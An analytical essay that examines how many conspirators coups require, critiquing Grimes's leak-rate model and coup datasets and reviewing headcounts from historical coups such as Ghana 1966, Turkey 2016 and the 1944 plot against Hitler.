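Grimes used the lowest rate, to favour the conspirators as much as possible. Even at that rate, keeping the chance of exposure below 5 per cent would limit a conspiracy to about 2,500 people over five years, 1,257 over ten and 125 over a century.

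On these figures, betrayal would hardly limit the size of a plot. Twelve plotters trying to keep their secret for a year would face a 0.005 per cent chance of exposure at the lowest rate and a 0.3 per cent chance at the highest. Under the simple formula with r = 0.1, the same 12 people would face a 72 per cent chance.

Much of this gap comes from the headcounts. The 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, and Grimes concedes that far fewer would have known about the programme. If 300 had known, the leak rate would be 100 times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the same objection to the Moon landing figure, which counts all 411,000 people employed by NASA at its peak. Hagen suggests that only a few hundred might have been in a position to give a hoax away.

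Grimes's leak rates would probably be too low for coups even if his headcounts were right. In all three scandals a government body kept the secret, and the person who revealed it risked retaliation from the state. Someone who reports a coup plot to the state can instead expect its protection.

The original paper also contained an error in its model of groups that shrink as their members die. Grimes's curve for 5,000 conspirators rose to a 38 per cent chance of exposure after 29 years and then fell. The chance that a secret has come out can never fall, because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out three days after publication in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*.

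Grimes had multiplied the leak rate in the final year by the whole length of the conspiracy. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) instead adds up the rate over time:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to t.

The correction did not change the results for groups of constant size, on which his main conclusions rest. For a single event whose participants gradually die off, he had estimated that the chance of exposure passes 5 per cent at about 650 people. The corrected figure is about 1,328 people for exposure within ten years.

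The corrected model still treats φ as a probability, which cannot exceed 1. If the calculation runs in years, a conspiracy of any size therefore needs at least about three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. A conspiracy of 411,000 NASA employees would take 3.7 years, but under two if the calculation runs in weeks, as it does in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021). Coup plots are much too small for this to matter.

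A more serious objection is that Grimes used only conspiracies that came to light. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, argues that nobody can work out what share of conspiracies fail without knowing how many remain hidden. A sample of only failures will tend to make leaks look too common, while counting whole staffs as conspirators makes them look too rare. Grimes accepts that the first bias may exist but thinks his cautious assumptions outweigh it, and he notes that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. It is hard to say which bias is larger. Another reader, commenting below nmrqip, objected that three cases with leak rates more than 50 times apart could not support a general rate. The paper's handling editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none.

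Hagen also doubts that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but little happened until Snowden produced proof seven years later. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Rulers, particularly those who hear many rumours, may also disbelieve informers. If a ruler believed and acted on only half of all reports, an r of 0.1 would in effect be 0.05, and a plot of 12 would survive 54 per cent of the time.

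Coady also argues that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their aim. This applies especially well to coups, whose leaders announce themselves on the first day. A coup plot has to stay secret only during the planning period, whereas a faked Moon landing would have to stay secret for ever.

### Plots that never launched

Machiavelli, whom Grimes quotes in his 2021 paper, wrote in 1517 that rulers had discovered and crushed many conspiracies at the very beginning. Lists of coups allow a rough check on this. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. An earlier version, which ran to 2023, had 205 conspiracies among 1,000 events. Conspiracies make up 76 of the 161 events added since, a much larger share, so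 the earlier version had probably missed many of them.

Taken at face value, the current list implies that 76 per cent of plots were launched. If every plot had involved 12 people, and every plot that was never launched had failed because a member reported it, r would be about 2.3 per cent. With 5 people per plot it would be 5.4 per cent, and with 50 about 0.6 per cent. None of these figures is a real estimate, because the list does not give the size of each plot and some governments uncover plots through surveillance.

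Not all the plots are real, either. The Center for Systemic Peace, a research group, lists coups from 1946 to 2015 and separates "plotted" coups, which officials said they had thwarted, from "alleged" plots, which officials announced with less formal legal proceedings. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, warn that authorities often use such allegations to justify repressing opposition leaders. They are confident that their list of successful coups is complete but call the coverage of both kinds of plot "more questionable".

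Governments may also have reasons to hide a real plot. If they announce one, every officer learns that some of his colleagues wanted the ruler gone, and according to the coordination models, such public information could encourage the next attempt.

These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions. If governments had invented half of the 281 conspiracies, the r for 12 people would fall from 2.3 to 1.2 per cent. If instead all 281 were real and governments had quietly crushed another 281, r would rise to 4 per cent.

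Plots that nobody discovered and the plotters dropped are even harder to count. The Cline Center has described its category as "thwarted conspiracies", which does not cover officers who lost their nerve and gave up. Orbach gives the example of Japan's Cherry Blossom Society, a group of middle-ranking officers who planned two coups in the early 1930s. They intended to massacre the country's political leaders, with naval bombers and poison gas among their weapons. They gave up both times when senior generals withdrew their support or seemed likely to resist.

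Plots like these stayed secret long enough to launch, so leaving them out makes betrayal look more common than it was. It also hides another limit on a plot's size. The Japanese officers had enough members to plan a coup but could not keep the allies they needed to carry it out.

### The plot against Hitler

On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb under a map table at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, and his fellow conspirators tried to take control of Berlin. That night Hitler blamed "a very small clique of ambitious officers". According to a historical paper by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, he probably did not believe this, since he also had a special commission of 400 investigators set up to look for more conspirators. His government had a motive to make the plot sound smaller than it was.

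Recent research estimates that about 200 people took part in the planning and several thousand belonged to a wider network. According to one account, the regime executed about 200 people who were directly involved in the plans. Another counts about 180 executions among the military resistance alone. These totals depend on whom the investigators caught, so they are a poor guide to how many people knew. Some of the conspirators were civilians. The historian Linda von Keyserlingk-Rehbein, in a volume from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2023), treats two of them, Carl Goerdeler and Wilhelm Leuschner, as central figures in the network.

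Two hundred people is far more than the simple formula allows. With r = 0.1, their chance of keeping the secret would be less than one in a billion. For them to have an even chance, r would have to be about one in 290, or about one in 4,000 if 3,000 people had known enough to report the plot.

How the conspirators recruited helps explain how r could be so low. New members usually heard of the plot from a friend, relative, neighbour or superior, so for most of them, informing would have meant betraying someone they knew. They also joined over several years. In Orbach's history of the conspiracy, as Kirkus Reviews summarises it, a tiny fraction of the members of some early groups turned to revolution in early 1938. They nearly launched a coup that year, during Hitler's aggression against Czechoslovakia, but abandoned it after Britain and France gave way to him. The network later grew as officers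 joined who feared defeat on the eastern front or had witnessed genocide. Stauffenberg eventually joined separate military, bureaucratic and civilian cliques into what Orbach calls a "wheel conspiracy".

The conspirators' secrecy was imperfect. In 1943, a raid on the Abwehr, the military intelligence service, led to the arrest of Hans von Dohnanyi and the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, according to an article in The Forward on the German resistance. The conspiracy continued for more than a year after their arrest, although in Grimes's model a single fatal leak ends a conspiracy. Waiting also made secrecy harder to maintain. Shannon writes in *The Plots Against Hitler*, a review of Orbach's book, that mounting frustration wore down the discipline that secrecy required.

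The July 1944 coup failed because Hitler survived. Its 200 planners had reached the day of the attempt, so the risk of betrayal does not set a fixed limit on the size of a plot. But one case cannot show that plots this large usually stay secret. Historians know the July plot in detail because it was launched and the regime that investigated it fell within a year. An equally large plot that an informer ended in its first month would have left far less evidence.

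Georg Elser, acting alone, nearly killed Hitler in 1939. He had no fellow conspirators who could betray him, but he also had nobody who could take over the government if he succeeded.

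## What the coup datasets record in place of headcounts

Political scientists have compiled several lists of coups since 1945, the longest with more than a thousand entries. The variables published by Powell and Thyne, the Cline Center and the Center for Systemic Peace do not include the number of people who took part, so researchers have had to use substitutes, such as whether crowds supported the coup or what rank its leader held.

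### The main lists of coups

Powell and Thyne's original list has 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. They started with 2,141 candidate events from 14 earlier studies, investigated 1,259 of them individually, and rejected about 810 of those, including 171 where they found no evidence that anything had happened, 167 where nobody had openly tried to seize power, and 153 where the event was fighting by rebels or insurgents.

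Powell still updates the list on his website, coding each event 1 for a failure or 2 for a success. In August 2026 he provisionally added an attempt in Niger and warned that substantial revisions would follow within weeks, so any current total is approximate. A chart in the Greek newspaper Proto Thema's *A Renewed Wave of Coups in Africa* (2023) shows about 220 African attempts up to July 2023, or 44 per cent of the world total, which implies about 500 attempts worldwide. The newspaper does not name the chart's dataset, but *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) gives similar figures from Powell and Thyne's data. It counts "112 coup attempts and 111 successful coups" in Africa since 1950, which makes 223 attempts if, as seems likely, the 112 are all failures.

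The Cline Center list is more than twice as long as Powell and Thyne's, partly because it includes thwarted plots. It also includes attempts to displace the leaders of other branches of government. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event and publishes them in a 365-page document. Its recent updates added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

The Cline Center took another 47 events from Colpus, a dataset that John Chin, David Carter and Joseph Wright introduced in 2021. Colpus separates coups that replace a whole regime from those that only change its leader. This difference could affect how many people a coup needs, since replacing one general with another threatens fewer people than replacing the entire ruling group. But it describes only a coup's aim, and plots with the same aim can differ greatly in size.

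The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall 2019) counts a coup as successful only if the new ruler exercises effective authority for at least a month, compared with a week in Powell and Thyne's list. It also leaves out countries whose population never passed 500,000. This excludes some of the states where a handful of people would have the best chance of taking over, including Seychelles, whose 1977 coup is on Powell and Thyne's list.

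Eschenauer-Engler and Herre's *Coup leaders* (2023) classifies 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 by whether the leader was a civilian or a junior, middle-ranking or senior military officer.

| Dataset | Years | What it lists | What it records about the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010, with later updates | 457 attempts in the original list, 227 successful | Nothing beyond the rule that the perpetrators belong to the state |
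| Cline Center, version 2.2.2 | 1945–early 2026 | 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts, 281 thwarted plots | Type of group that began the coup and fate of the ruler |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1946–2018 | Successful coups, failed coups, discovered plots and alleged plots | Leader of the coup and number of deaths |
| Eschenauer-Engler and Herre | 1950–2020 | 474 coups | Whether the leader was a civilian or a soldier, and the soldier's rank |

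### Why the lists have no headcounts

Most of the evidence behind these lists comes from the press. Powell and Thyne took 77 per cent of their listed sources from the New York Times, their default source because other researchers could easily find it. A correspondent writing the morning after a coup can report who read the statement on the radio and which buildings the soldiers hold, but is much less likely to know how many people had heard the plan a week earlier. Trials may later produce better figures, but they mostly follow failed coups, because successful plotters are rarely prosecuted while they hold power.

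Headcounts would also be hard to code consistently. When the Cline Center rebuilt its dataset, it removed variables on which its coders had not agreed often enough (Cline Center 2020). Two coders could read the same reports of the Turkish trials and disagree about whether the conscripts had taken part in a coup. To produce a useful figure, they would first have to agree on which layer of participants to count.

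The closest thing to a headcount in these datasets is the number of deaths, which Marshall and Marshall record for each event. It includes plotters whom the government executed afterwards, and is entered as 999 when no estimate exists. Deaths are a poor guide to participation because they depend on how hard people fought and how harshly the winners behaved. Thousands of people may have taken part in a bloodless coup, and only 20 in a gunfight in a palace corridor.

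### Popular and conspiratorial coups

Because participation figures are rarely available, Baker and colleagues assumed that more than 90 per cent of potential participants joined coups labelled popular and fewer than 10 per cent joined those labelled conspiratorial. They credit the labels to Powell and Thyne's data when describing their model, but to the Cline Center in the estimation section. The Cline Center must be the source, because Powell and Thyne's list records success or failure, and they deliberately removed plots and popular protests from it. The Cline Center has variables for both, as the documentation of an earlier version confirms. That version, Peyton, Bajjalieh and colleagues' *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* (2023), has 981 events.

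In Peyton and colleagues' data, a conspiracy is a plot thwarted before its launch, so the label describes how far the plot got, regardless of its size. A plot by 200 officers whom the police arrested the night before would count as a conspiracy, but a plot by three generals who deposed a president would not.

Baker and colleagues' results are what this definition would produce.

| Label | Failed | Succeeded | Success rate |
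|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial, treated as under 10% participation | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 254 | 305 | 55% |
| Popular, treated as over 90% participation | 11 | 71 | 87% |

They conclude that participation is strongly associated with success, but all 198 conspiratorial coups failed because the label covers only thwarted plots. Their failure is therefore not evidence that small plots always fail. The label excludes small plots that won, the cases that matter most for the number of conspirators. Any such coups must be among the 305 successes with neither label, which make up 81 per cent of all successes.

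The Cline Center applies the popular label to popular revolts, which usually involve civilians, so the label does not show how many of an army's officers joined. If the potential participants are instead all the citizens of a country, hardly any revolt has come close to 90 per cent participation. Popular coups succeeded 87 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for coups with neither label. Crowds may well have helped, but they may also have come out to celebrate coups that had already won.

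Baker and colleagues warn against reading the labels as literal participation rates and say the labels only need to rank attacks by size. However, their equations use 10 and 90 per cent as numbers, and the estimate of σ, the error in people's readings of regime strength, depends on them. If regimes weaker than 0.5 fall and people join when their own reading is below 0.5, fewer than 10 per cent join when the regime's strength is above 0.5 + 1.28σ, and fewer than 20 per cent join when it is above 0.5 + 0.84σ. If the labels stood for 20 and 80 per cent instead, σ would have to be about 1.5 times as large to put the same coups in the same groups.

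On this rough calculation, their estimate would rise from 1.0 to about 1.5 for the model without country information, and from the usual 1.75 to about 2.7 for the fuller models. The second figure is above 2.51, the limit below which their model is sure to have a single equilibrium. The calculation holds the cutoff at 0.5, although it varies by country in the fitted model. Still, a conclusion about how well officers judge their chances should not depend this much on a choice between 10 and 20 per cent.

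### How often coups succeed

Published success rates for coups differ partly because researchers disagree about which failures to count. Leaving thwarted plots out of the Cline Center's list raises its success rate from 41 to 54 per cent.

| Events counted | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne's attempts, 1950–2010 | 227 | 457 | 50% |
| Cline Center, launched attempts only | 472 | 880 | 54% |
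| Cline Center, thwarted plots included | 472 | 1,161 | 41% |
| Baker and colleagues' country-years, 1950–2021 | 376 | 839 | 45% |
| The same without the conspiratorial label | 376 | 641 | 59% |

The 45 per cent success rate that Baker and colleagues report for country-years with an attempt thus appears to include many years in which nobody launched a coup. Their rate without those years is higher than the Cline Center's rate for launched attempts, probably because they combine all the events in a country in one year. If they code a year with one failure and one success as a success, they don't count the failure.

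Powell and Thyne found that about half of coup attempts succeeded in most regions, ranging from 46 per cent in the Middle East to 56 per cent in Asia. They noticed a rise in their most recent data, with 12 of the 18 attempts since 2003 succeeding. But if each attempt had an even chance, 12 or more of the 18 would succeed about 12 per cent of the time, so the rise could easily be luck.

A success rate of about half is compatible with core groups of plotters of almost any size. Researchers could use it to narrow the range of sizes only if they also knew how the chance of success changes with each additional plotter, and they can't measure that without the missing headcounts.

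### The rank of the leader

The coup leader's rank is the most informative substitute for a headcount, because it determines how many people he can order to take part rather than recruit. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre find that soldiers lead most coups and civilians only a few. Senior officers are the largest group of leaders, but middle-ranking and junior soldiers also lead a substantial share. The likelihood of democracy after a successful coup also differs among the three groups.

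Singh found that coups with higher-ranking leaders succeed more often, and Albrecht and colleagues found the same for officers who already belonged to the political elite. The simplest explanation is that a general needs fewer willing people than a captain.

However, rank is only a rough measure of how many people an officer can command. Armies differ in size and structure, which was one of Eschenauer-Engler and Herre's reasons for building a new dataset. A major may be among the most senior officers in a small army, but thousands of people may outrank him in a large one. Rank also does not guarantee obedience. When General Echevarria tried to overthrow the Dominican Republic's Council of State in January 1962, the coup collapsed within 48 hours and his own men arrested him, according to Marshall and Marshall.

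The leader's rank also describes only one person. If the lists went back to 1944, one coder might enter the July plot against Hitler under Stauffenberg, a colonel, and another under Ludwig Beck, the retired general whom the plotters wanted as head of state. Neither entry would show that about 200 people had helped plan it.

Generals could also succeed more often because they are more cautious. In the coordination models, plotters act once their chance of success reaches 1/(1 + b), where b is the gain from success relative to the loss from failure. A general with a comfortable post might gain half as much as he could lose (b = 0.5), so he would wait until his chance reached two thirds. A captain with little to lose might have b = 3 and act at one quarter. If both act as soon as they reach their thresholds, generals will succeed 67 per cent of the time and captains 25 per cent, even if a general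 and a captain in the same circumstances would have the same chance.

The success rates cannot distinguish this explanation from the idea that generals need fewer allies, because the datasets do not record what the plotters stood to gain or lose. Both are probably partly true. Estimating the number of conspirators from success rates by rank would require knowing how much of the difference each explains.

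### Capturing the ruler

Another possible sign of a coup's strength is whether the plotters captured or killed the ruler, which seems to go with success. Iraqi plotters killed King Faisal in 1958 and took power. The plotters against Hitler in July 1944 and Erdoğan in 2016 failed to capture or kill the ruler, and both coups collapsed. But capture is not always enough, since the Soviet plotters of 1991 detained Gorbachev and still failed.

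To measure how much capturing the ruler helps a coup succeed, a researcher would need to know how often plotters captured the ruler in failed attempts as well as successful ones. The Cline Center's data cover hundreds of cases, and in Peyton and colleagues' version, eight of the 22 variables deal with the ruler's fate, including death, injury, arrest, trial and exile. But the documentation defines all eight for a deposed executive, so they leave out a ruler who escaped from the palace, rallied the army and stayed in office.

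Even if capturing the leader reliably predicted a coup's success, it would be hard to infer the number of plotters from that. A small party can arrest a president whose guards are asleep, and a larger one can fight its way in. A few people can also do it if one of them commands the guard. In that case, the plotters' choice of recruit causes both the capture and the coup's success.

### Coups that were not worth launching

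If plotters wait for a weak government, as Capozza argues, the lists will exaggerate the power of a small group. Suppose a dozen officers in each of 100 countries are considering a coup, with a 5 per cent chance of success in 80 of the countries and a 50 per cent chance in the other 20. If only the groups with a 50 per cent chance act, the lists will show 20 attempts and about 10 successes.

A researcher who knew the size of every group would find that groups of a dozen officers succeed half the time. If all 100 groups had acted, only about 14 would have succeeded.

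Many of the attempts also come from a few vulnerable countries. Proto Thema's chart lists 17 attempts in Sudan, 11 in Burundi, and 10 each in Ghana and Sierra Leone, together more than a fifth of Africa's total. Officers in such countries have seen coups succeed and know how their colleagues behaved, so a core group of plotters there may need fewer members than in an army without that experience.

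The lists also exclude some rulers who fell because soldiers did nothing. In Bangladesh in 1990, after protests had paralysed President Ershad's government, senior army officers told him they were unwilling to intervene, and he announced his resignation. Marshall and Marshall class this as a resignation because nobody inside the state had seized power. That is reasonable for a list of coups, but it removes a case in which soldiers, without a core group of plotters, helped bring down a ruler.

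### Rich, long-standing democracies

The most serious gap in the lists concerns rich, long-standing democracies. Baker and colleagues compared country-years with no coup, a failed coup and a successful coup. They took their democracy scores from the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic).

| Average for the country-year | No coup | Failed coup | Successful coup |
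|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, converted from logarithms | about $5,400 | about $3,100 | about $3,100 |
| Years since the last change of regime | 16.9 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| Polity score | −0.5 | −2.4 | −4.0 |

Successful coups typically happened in poor countries with young and fairly autocratic regimes. The failed group probably includes the thwarted plots, so it mixes attempts that soldiers defeated with attempts that never began. Income hardly differs between failed and successful coups, which suggests that wealth has more to do with whether people attempt coups than with whether they succeed.

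The fitted model gives a similar result. Higher income, an older regime and a more democratic government are all associated with fewer attempts, but none has a clear effect on the strength of the regime once an attempt begins. This could mean that a rich democracy is no harder to overthrow than a poor dictatorship and that its officers have less to gain from trying, but it does not prove it.

That conclusion relies on the model's assumption that a regime's strength does not affect whether anyone attempts a coup. If officers in a rich democracy never attempt a coup because they know they would lose, the model can only explain their inaction by a small prize. The data cannot distinguish a country whose officers are content from one whose officers consider a coup hopeless, though a successful coup could require far more conspirators in the second.

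The model's coefficients suggest that the relevant cases are rare. Suppose a country has an income of $3,000 per person, a five-year-old regime, a Polity score of −4 and an 8 per cent chance of an attempt in a given year, the average for the whole sample. If its income were $36,000, its regime 60 years old and its Polity score 10, with everything else the same, its chance would be about 0.9 per cent. Twenty such countries would together have an attempt about once every six years, and some of those attempts would be plots that never launched.

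Powell and Thyne's list has 12 European coup attempts in 61 years, four of which succeeded. This record is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10 to 65 per cent. The 12 presumably include the Soviet coup attempt of 1991, so not all of them were in rich democracies.

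## Headcounts from coups by military officers

Historians, reporters and courts have counted the participants in some coups, but they rarely counted the same kind of participant. Several of the smallest figures come from one paragraph of a book published in 1970.

### Three figures from one paragraph

In *The Barrel of a Gun*, the South African journalist Ruth First (1970) wrote that Colonel Mobutu, the Congolese army's chief of staff, took the capital in 1960 with 200 men. She wrote that 60 paratroopers overthrew General Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in December 1967, and that 500 soldiers from Ghana's army of 10,000 toppled Kwame Nkrumah in 1966, though his political machine had looked like one of the most formidable in Africa.

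Baynham's *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa* (1986) gives the same three figures to show that coups "have usually involved only a few hundred troops". He gives no note for the figures, and his sentence on Ghana matches First's almost word for word, so he probably repeated her figures rather than making an independent count.

Ruth First relied mainly on interviews with participants and close witnesses, whom she met in Africa between 1964 and 1968, and also used official accounts and press coverage. Her interviewees could describe who made the decisions, but few would have had a reason to count the troops. Her longer accounts of the Congo and Dahomey coups, later in the same book, don't give the number of soldiers, so they can't be used to check the figures of 200 and 60.

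She also chose the three cases to show that seizing power had become "so effortless". Elsewhere in the book, First reports that Sudan's commander-in-chief moved 4,000 troops into the capital in 1958. Her three small forces average about 250 men, and including Sudan raises the average to about 1,200.

The figure of 200 for the Congo coup is also hard to generalise from. The army had mutinied within five days of independence and broken into armed bands that any politician could use. First notes that nobody else in the capital personally controlled a force as large as Mobutu's. Four days before he acted, the United Nations had given him five million francs to pay the army. His 200 men therefore faced a fragmented army whose wages came through him, and their success is weak evidence of what 200 could do against a united one.

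### Ghana in 1966

Of the three cases, First describes only Ghana in enough detail to separate the layers. In her full account, Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka moved on the capital with some 600 men. She earlier gave the figure as 500 and does not explain the difference. His column was 5 or 6 per cent of the army by either figure.

Accounts differ on how many people planned the coup. In the army's version, Kotoka and Major Akwasi Afrifa conceived it in February 1966, after five hours alone on the road, and then brought in John Harlley, the commissioner of police. Three weeks after the coup, Harlley gave a speech describing a much older conspiracy that he had led. His version also gave honourable roles to people whose support the new government wanted. First compares this to a cabinet rewarding its election campaigners, and notes that the list of leading conspirators kept growing.

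Outsiders also claimed credit for the coup. A man in London announced that he had directed it as a CIA-trained agent. When he flew to Accra, the new rulers presented him to the press under armed guard, and he withdrew the claim.

First concludes that the inner circle had three members: Kotoka, Afrifa and Harlley. She names four other people who knew the aim before the coup began. Harlley's deputy, A. K. Deku, helped to plan the arrests. Lieutenant-Colonel John Addy, a garrison commander, knew but took no part in the fighting. Major Coker-Appiah and Colonel A. K. Ocran, whose brigade was stationed in Accra, heard of the plan only hours beforehand. The plotting core therefore had three or four members counting only the main planners, or at least seven counting everyone she names as having known. More than seven people knew in total, because Ocran also told several of his commanders that evening.

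Ocran is difficult to place in any layer because he knew of the plot in advance but behaved like an officer waiting to see who would win. He agreed to join partly because Kotoka's men were already under orders to move, and he could not see how anyone would explain that away. He then tried to have the coup postponed. During the first hours he sat in the government's operations room, playing for time while accepting orders from the air force and navy commanders to resist the coup. His troops reached the main battle hours late.

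Kotoka's 600 troops needed help from Ocran's brigade. The fight for the presidential residence was still undecided when Kotoka announced on the radio that he had taken power, and the defenders surrendered only after the brigade arrived. Ruth First writes that the coup came "within a hairsbreadth of failing" because so little of the army supported it.

The police, who outnumbered the army, also arrested Nkrumah's leading supporters across the country and ran it for the first 24 hours. First does not say how many police took part. Most of them did not know the purpose of their preparations, and Harlley later apologised to his senior officers for not telling them. Saying that 500 soldiers toppled Nkrumah therefore leaves out a brigade, a national police force and several people who planned the coup.

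The membership of the new ruling council doesn't show who plotted the coup either. The council had eight members, four from the army and four from the police, and its chairman, General Ankrah, heard of the coup only when it was under way. The conspirators wanted him as chairman because he outranked them.

### Officers' movements and revolts from the ranks

The core group behind Egypt's 1952 coup is better documented, because its planners had formed a secret organisation, the Free Officers, whose leaders later governed the country. Nasser's inner committee had nine members before the coup. It became the Revolutionary Command Council and grew to 14, partly by adding General Naguib and others who had played important parts on the night. Estimates of the wider movement reach a few hundred officers, but members did not necessarily know the date or have a task.

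In Libya in 1969, the council led by Muammar Gaddafi had 12 members, and the usual figure for the officers and soldiers who carried out the coup is about 70. The members' names took time to emerge, and Ruth First, who finished her book two months after the coup, could say only that the council included two army officers. Both councils are good evidence of who ruled afterwards, but the Ghanaian example shows that members of such a body did not necessarily plan the coup.

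Low-ranking soldiers have also overthrown governments. In Sierra Leone in April 1968, according to First, a group of "perhaps a dozen", mostly privates with a few non-commissioned officers, acted at two barracks and brought down a military government. They announced that they had arrested the entire officer corps, and the country soon returned to civilian rule. The army had one battalion and fewer than 50 officers. Its soldiers were angry about pay and conditions, so very few needed persuading that a change was desirable. The number who joined the dozen is unknown.

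A similar revolt from below failed in Ghana in April 1967. Its leader, Lieutenant Samuel Arthur, told people that no lieutenant had yet led a successful coup in Africa and that he meant to be the first. He planned to exclude all officers ranked colonel or above from his government. Accounts usually put his force at about 120 men, twice the number of paratroopers in First's account of Dahomey, but the origin of that figure is unclear.

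*Coup plotters Lts. Arthur and Yeboah executed at Teshie Range*, published by the EAUMF, a foundation that posts notes on Ghanaian history, describes how the attempt ended. Officers gathered in their mess told Arthur that they were waiting for his instructions. He left his gun outside, as the mess rules required, and they arrested him. Other officers disarmed his men. Kotoka and one other government soldier died in the attempt, and the authorities executed Arthur and his fellow lieutenant Moses Yeboah. The story comes from a recollection published half a century later, so some details may have been embellished.

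A seemingly precise headcount for Nigeria's coup of January 1966 mixes planners with other participants. Ruth First reports that 13 young officers met at a major's house in Lagos for a final briefing. Some belonged to the inner planning circle and others had only been chosen to take part, but she does not say how many were in each group. The figure also excludes the plotters in other cities. In Kaduna, in the north, Major Nzeogwu led a detachment whose soldiers learned the purpose of their mission only on the road. He said afterwards that any of them could have dropped out, and that they had bullets while he was unarmed.

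The plotters killed the prime minister and ended his government, but they never ruled. General Ironsi, whom they had tried to arrest, rallied the army against them and then took power himself. Major Ifeajuna, one of the Lagos leaders, escaped to Ghana and asked Nkrumah for arms and a hundred men to complete the coup. The coup would count as a success under the coding rule in *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, which requires only that the leader lose power during the event, but it failed O'Kane's test, which requires the conspirators to install a government of their choosing.

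### Commanders and palace guards

A few people can move a much larger force if they already command it. In Sudan in 1958, General Ibrahim Abboud had the authority to move 4,000 troops into the capital, and the government resisted little because the prime minister, Abdallah Khalil, had wanted the army to step in. First calls it "a coup by courtesy". Abboud then formed a supreme council of 13. First does not say how many officers helped him plan the coup, and the 4,000 troops were under his orders but may not have wanted a coup themselves.

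Chile's 1973 coup had a four-man junta: the commanders of the army, navy and air force and the head of the national police. Together they commanded nearly all the armed men in the state. The core plotters also included other officers, who had been preparing the coup for months. General Pinochet, the army commander, is usually thought to have committed to the coup only about two days before it began. He later claimed in a memoir to have been planning it for much longer, but most historians do not believe him.

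In Niger in July 2023, General Abdourahamane Tiani used the presidential guard, which he commanded, to detain President Mohamed Bazoum. Ten men in uniform appeared on television that night to announce the takeover. The next day the army command accepted it, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed between the forces. The ten were the men willing to show their faces, and the core group of conspirators may have been smaller or larger.

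The failed Ethiopian coup of December 1960 also began with a small leadership and a guard close to the ruler. First names the commander of the Imperial Bodyguard and his younger brother, a provincial governor, as the principal conspirators, joined by the head of the security service and the police commissioner. She writes that only a handful of the country's 400 to 500 graduates were known to be fully committed beforehand. Students demonstrated in support once the coup had begun. But the bodyguard acted alone, and the army, the territorial force and the air force defeated it. The reaction of the rest of the armed forces separated this failure from the successful coup.

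### Large forces that lost

Some failed coups had more troops than most successful ones. About 20 junior officers seized central Tokyo in February 1936 with, by most counts, close to 1,500 soldiers. Few of the soldiers had helped plan the coup, and many were recent conscripts.

In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters announced an eight-member State Committee on the State of Emergency, which included the vice-president, the prime minister, the ministers of defence and the interior, and the head of the KGB. They formally controlled millions of armed people, and they sent several thousand soldiers into Moscow. The committee was mostly civilian officials, so this was hardly a coup by military officers like Egypt's. The core was also larger than eight, because General Valentin Varennikov and Gorbachev's chief of staff, Valery Boldin, took part without sitting on the committee.

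The best official count of the force that began a coup comes from Turkey, where the General Staff said in July 2016 that 8,651 military personnel, about 1.5 per cent of the armed forces, had taken part in that month's coup attempt. A third of them were enlisted soldiers (1,676) or cadets (1,214). Conscripts and cadets were the groups whose knowledge of the plot was most disputed at the later trials.

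The General Staff had a reason to prefer a low figure because it wanted to show that the army as a whole had stayed loyal. The government, which dismissed many thousands more soldiers over the following years, had a reason to describe a wide conspiracy. Prosecutors named 38 people as members of the council they believed had run the coup.

The officers who took power in Turkey's successful coup of May 1960 formed a National Unity Committee, which also had 38 members. That figure counts the people who governed after the coup, while the 2016 figure counts the people prosecutors accused after the attempt failed. Still, nothing suggests that the core group in 2016 was much smaller. The chief of the general staff did not support the plotters in either year, and they detained him both times. The rest of the army accepted the outcome in 1960, but in 2016 senior commanders outside the plot declared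 against it, and police officers and civilians resisted in the streets.

### Plots and attempts in 2025 and 2026

Recent events in West Africa show how such figures first appear. Reporters mostly have arrests to count.

| Event | People reported | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2025 | Two generals and several dozen soldiers arrested | Alleged plot, no launch |
| Nigeria, October 2025 | 16 officers arrested at first, 36 service members later tried | Alleged plot, no launch |
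| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | | Soldiers took power |
| Benin, December 2025 | 8 soldiers in the broadcast, about 30 people detained | Failed within hours |
| Niger, August 2026 | "Dozens" of soldiers killed or arrested | Failed |

The table has no headcount for its one successful coup, in Guinea-Bissau. Semafor's *Benin says it quelled a coup attempt* (2025) mentions that takeover but does not give the number of participants. New rulers do not arrest their own supporters, so a successful coup leaves no list of suspects to count.

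In Benin, soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri announced in a broadcast on 7 December 2025 that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Eight of them appeared in the broadcast, according to Africanews (2025). The government had arrested at least 14 people by the next day, according to DW, and about 30 were in detention eleven days later, according to TRT Afrika's *Benin president says 'young soldiers with no command' deceived into coup attempt* (2025). Tigri and several others were still free, so even the highest figure was incomplete.

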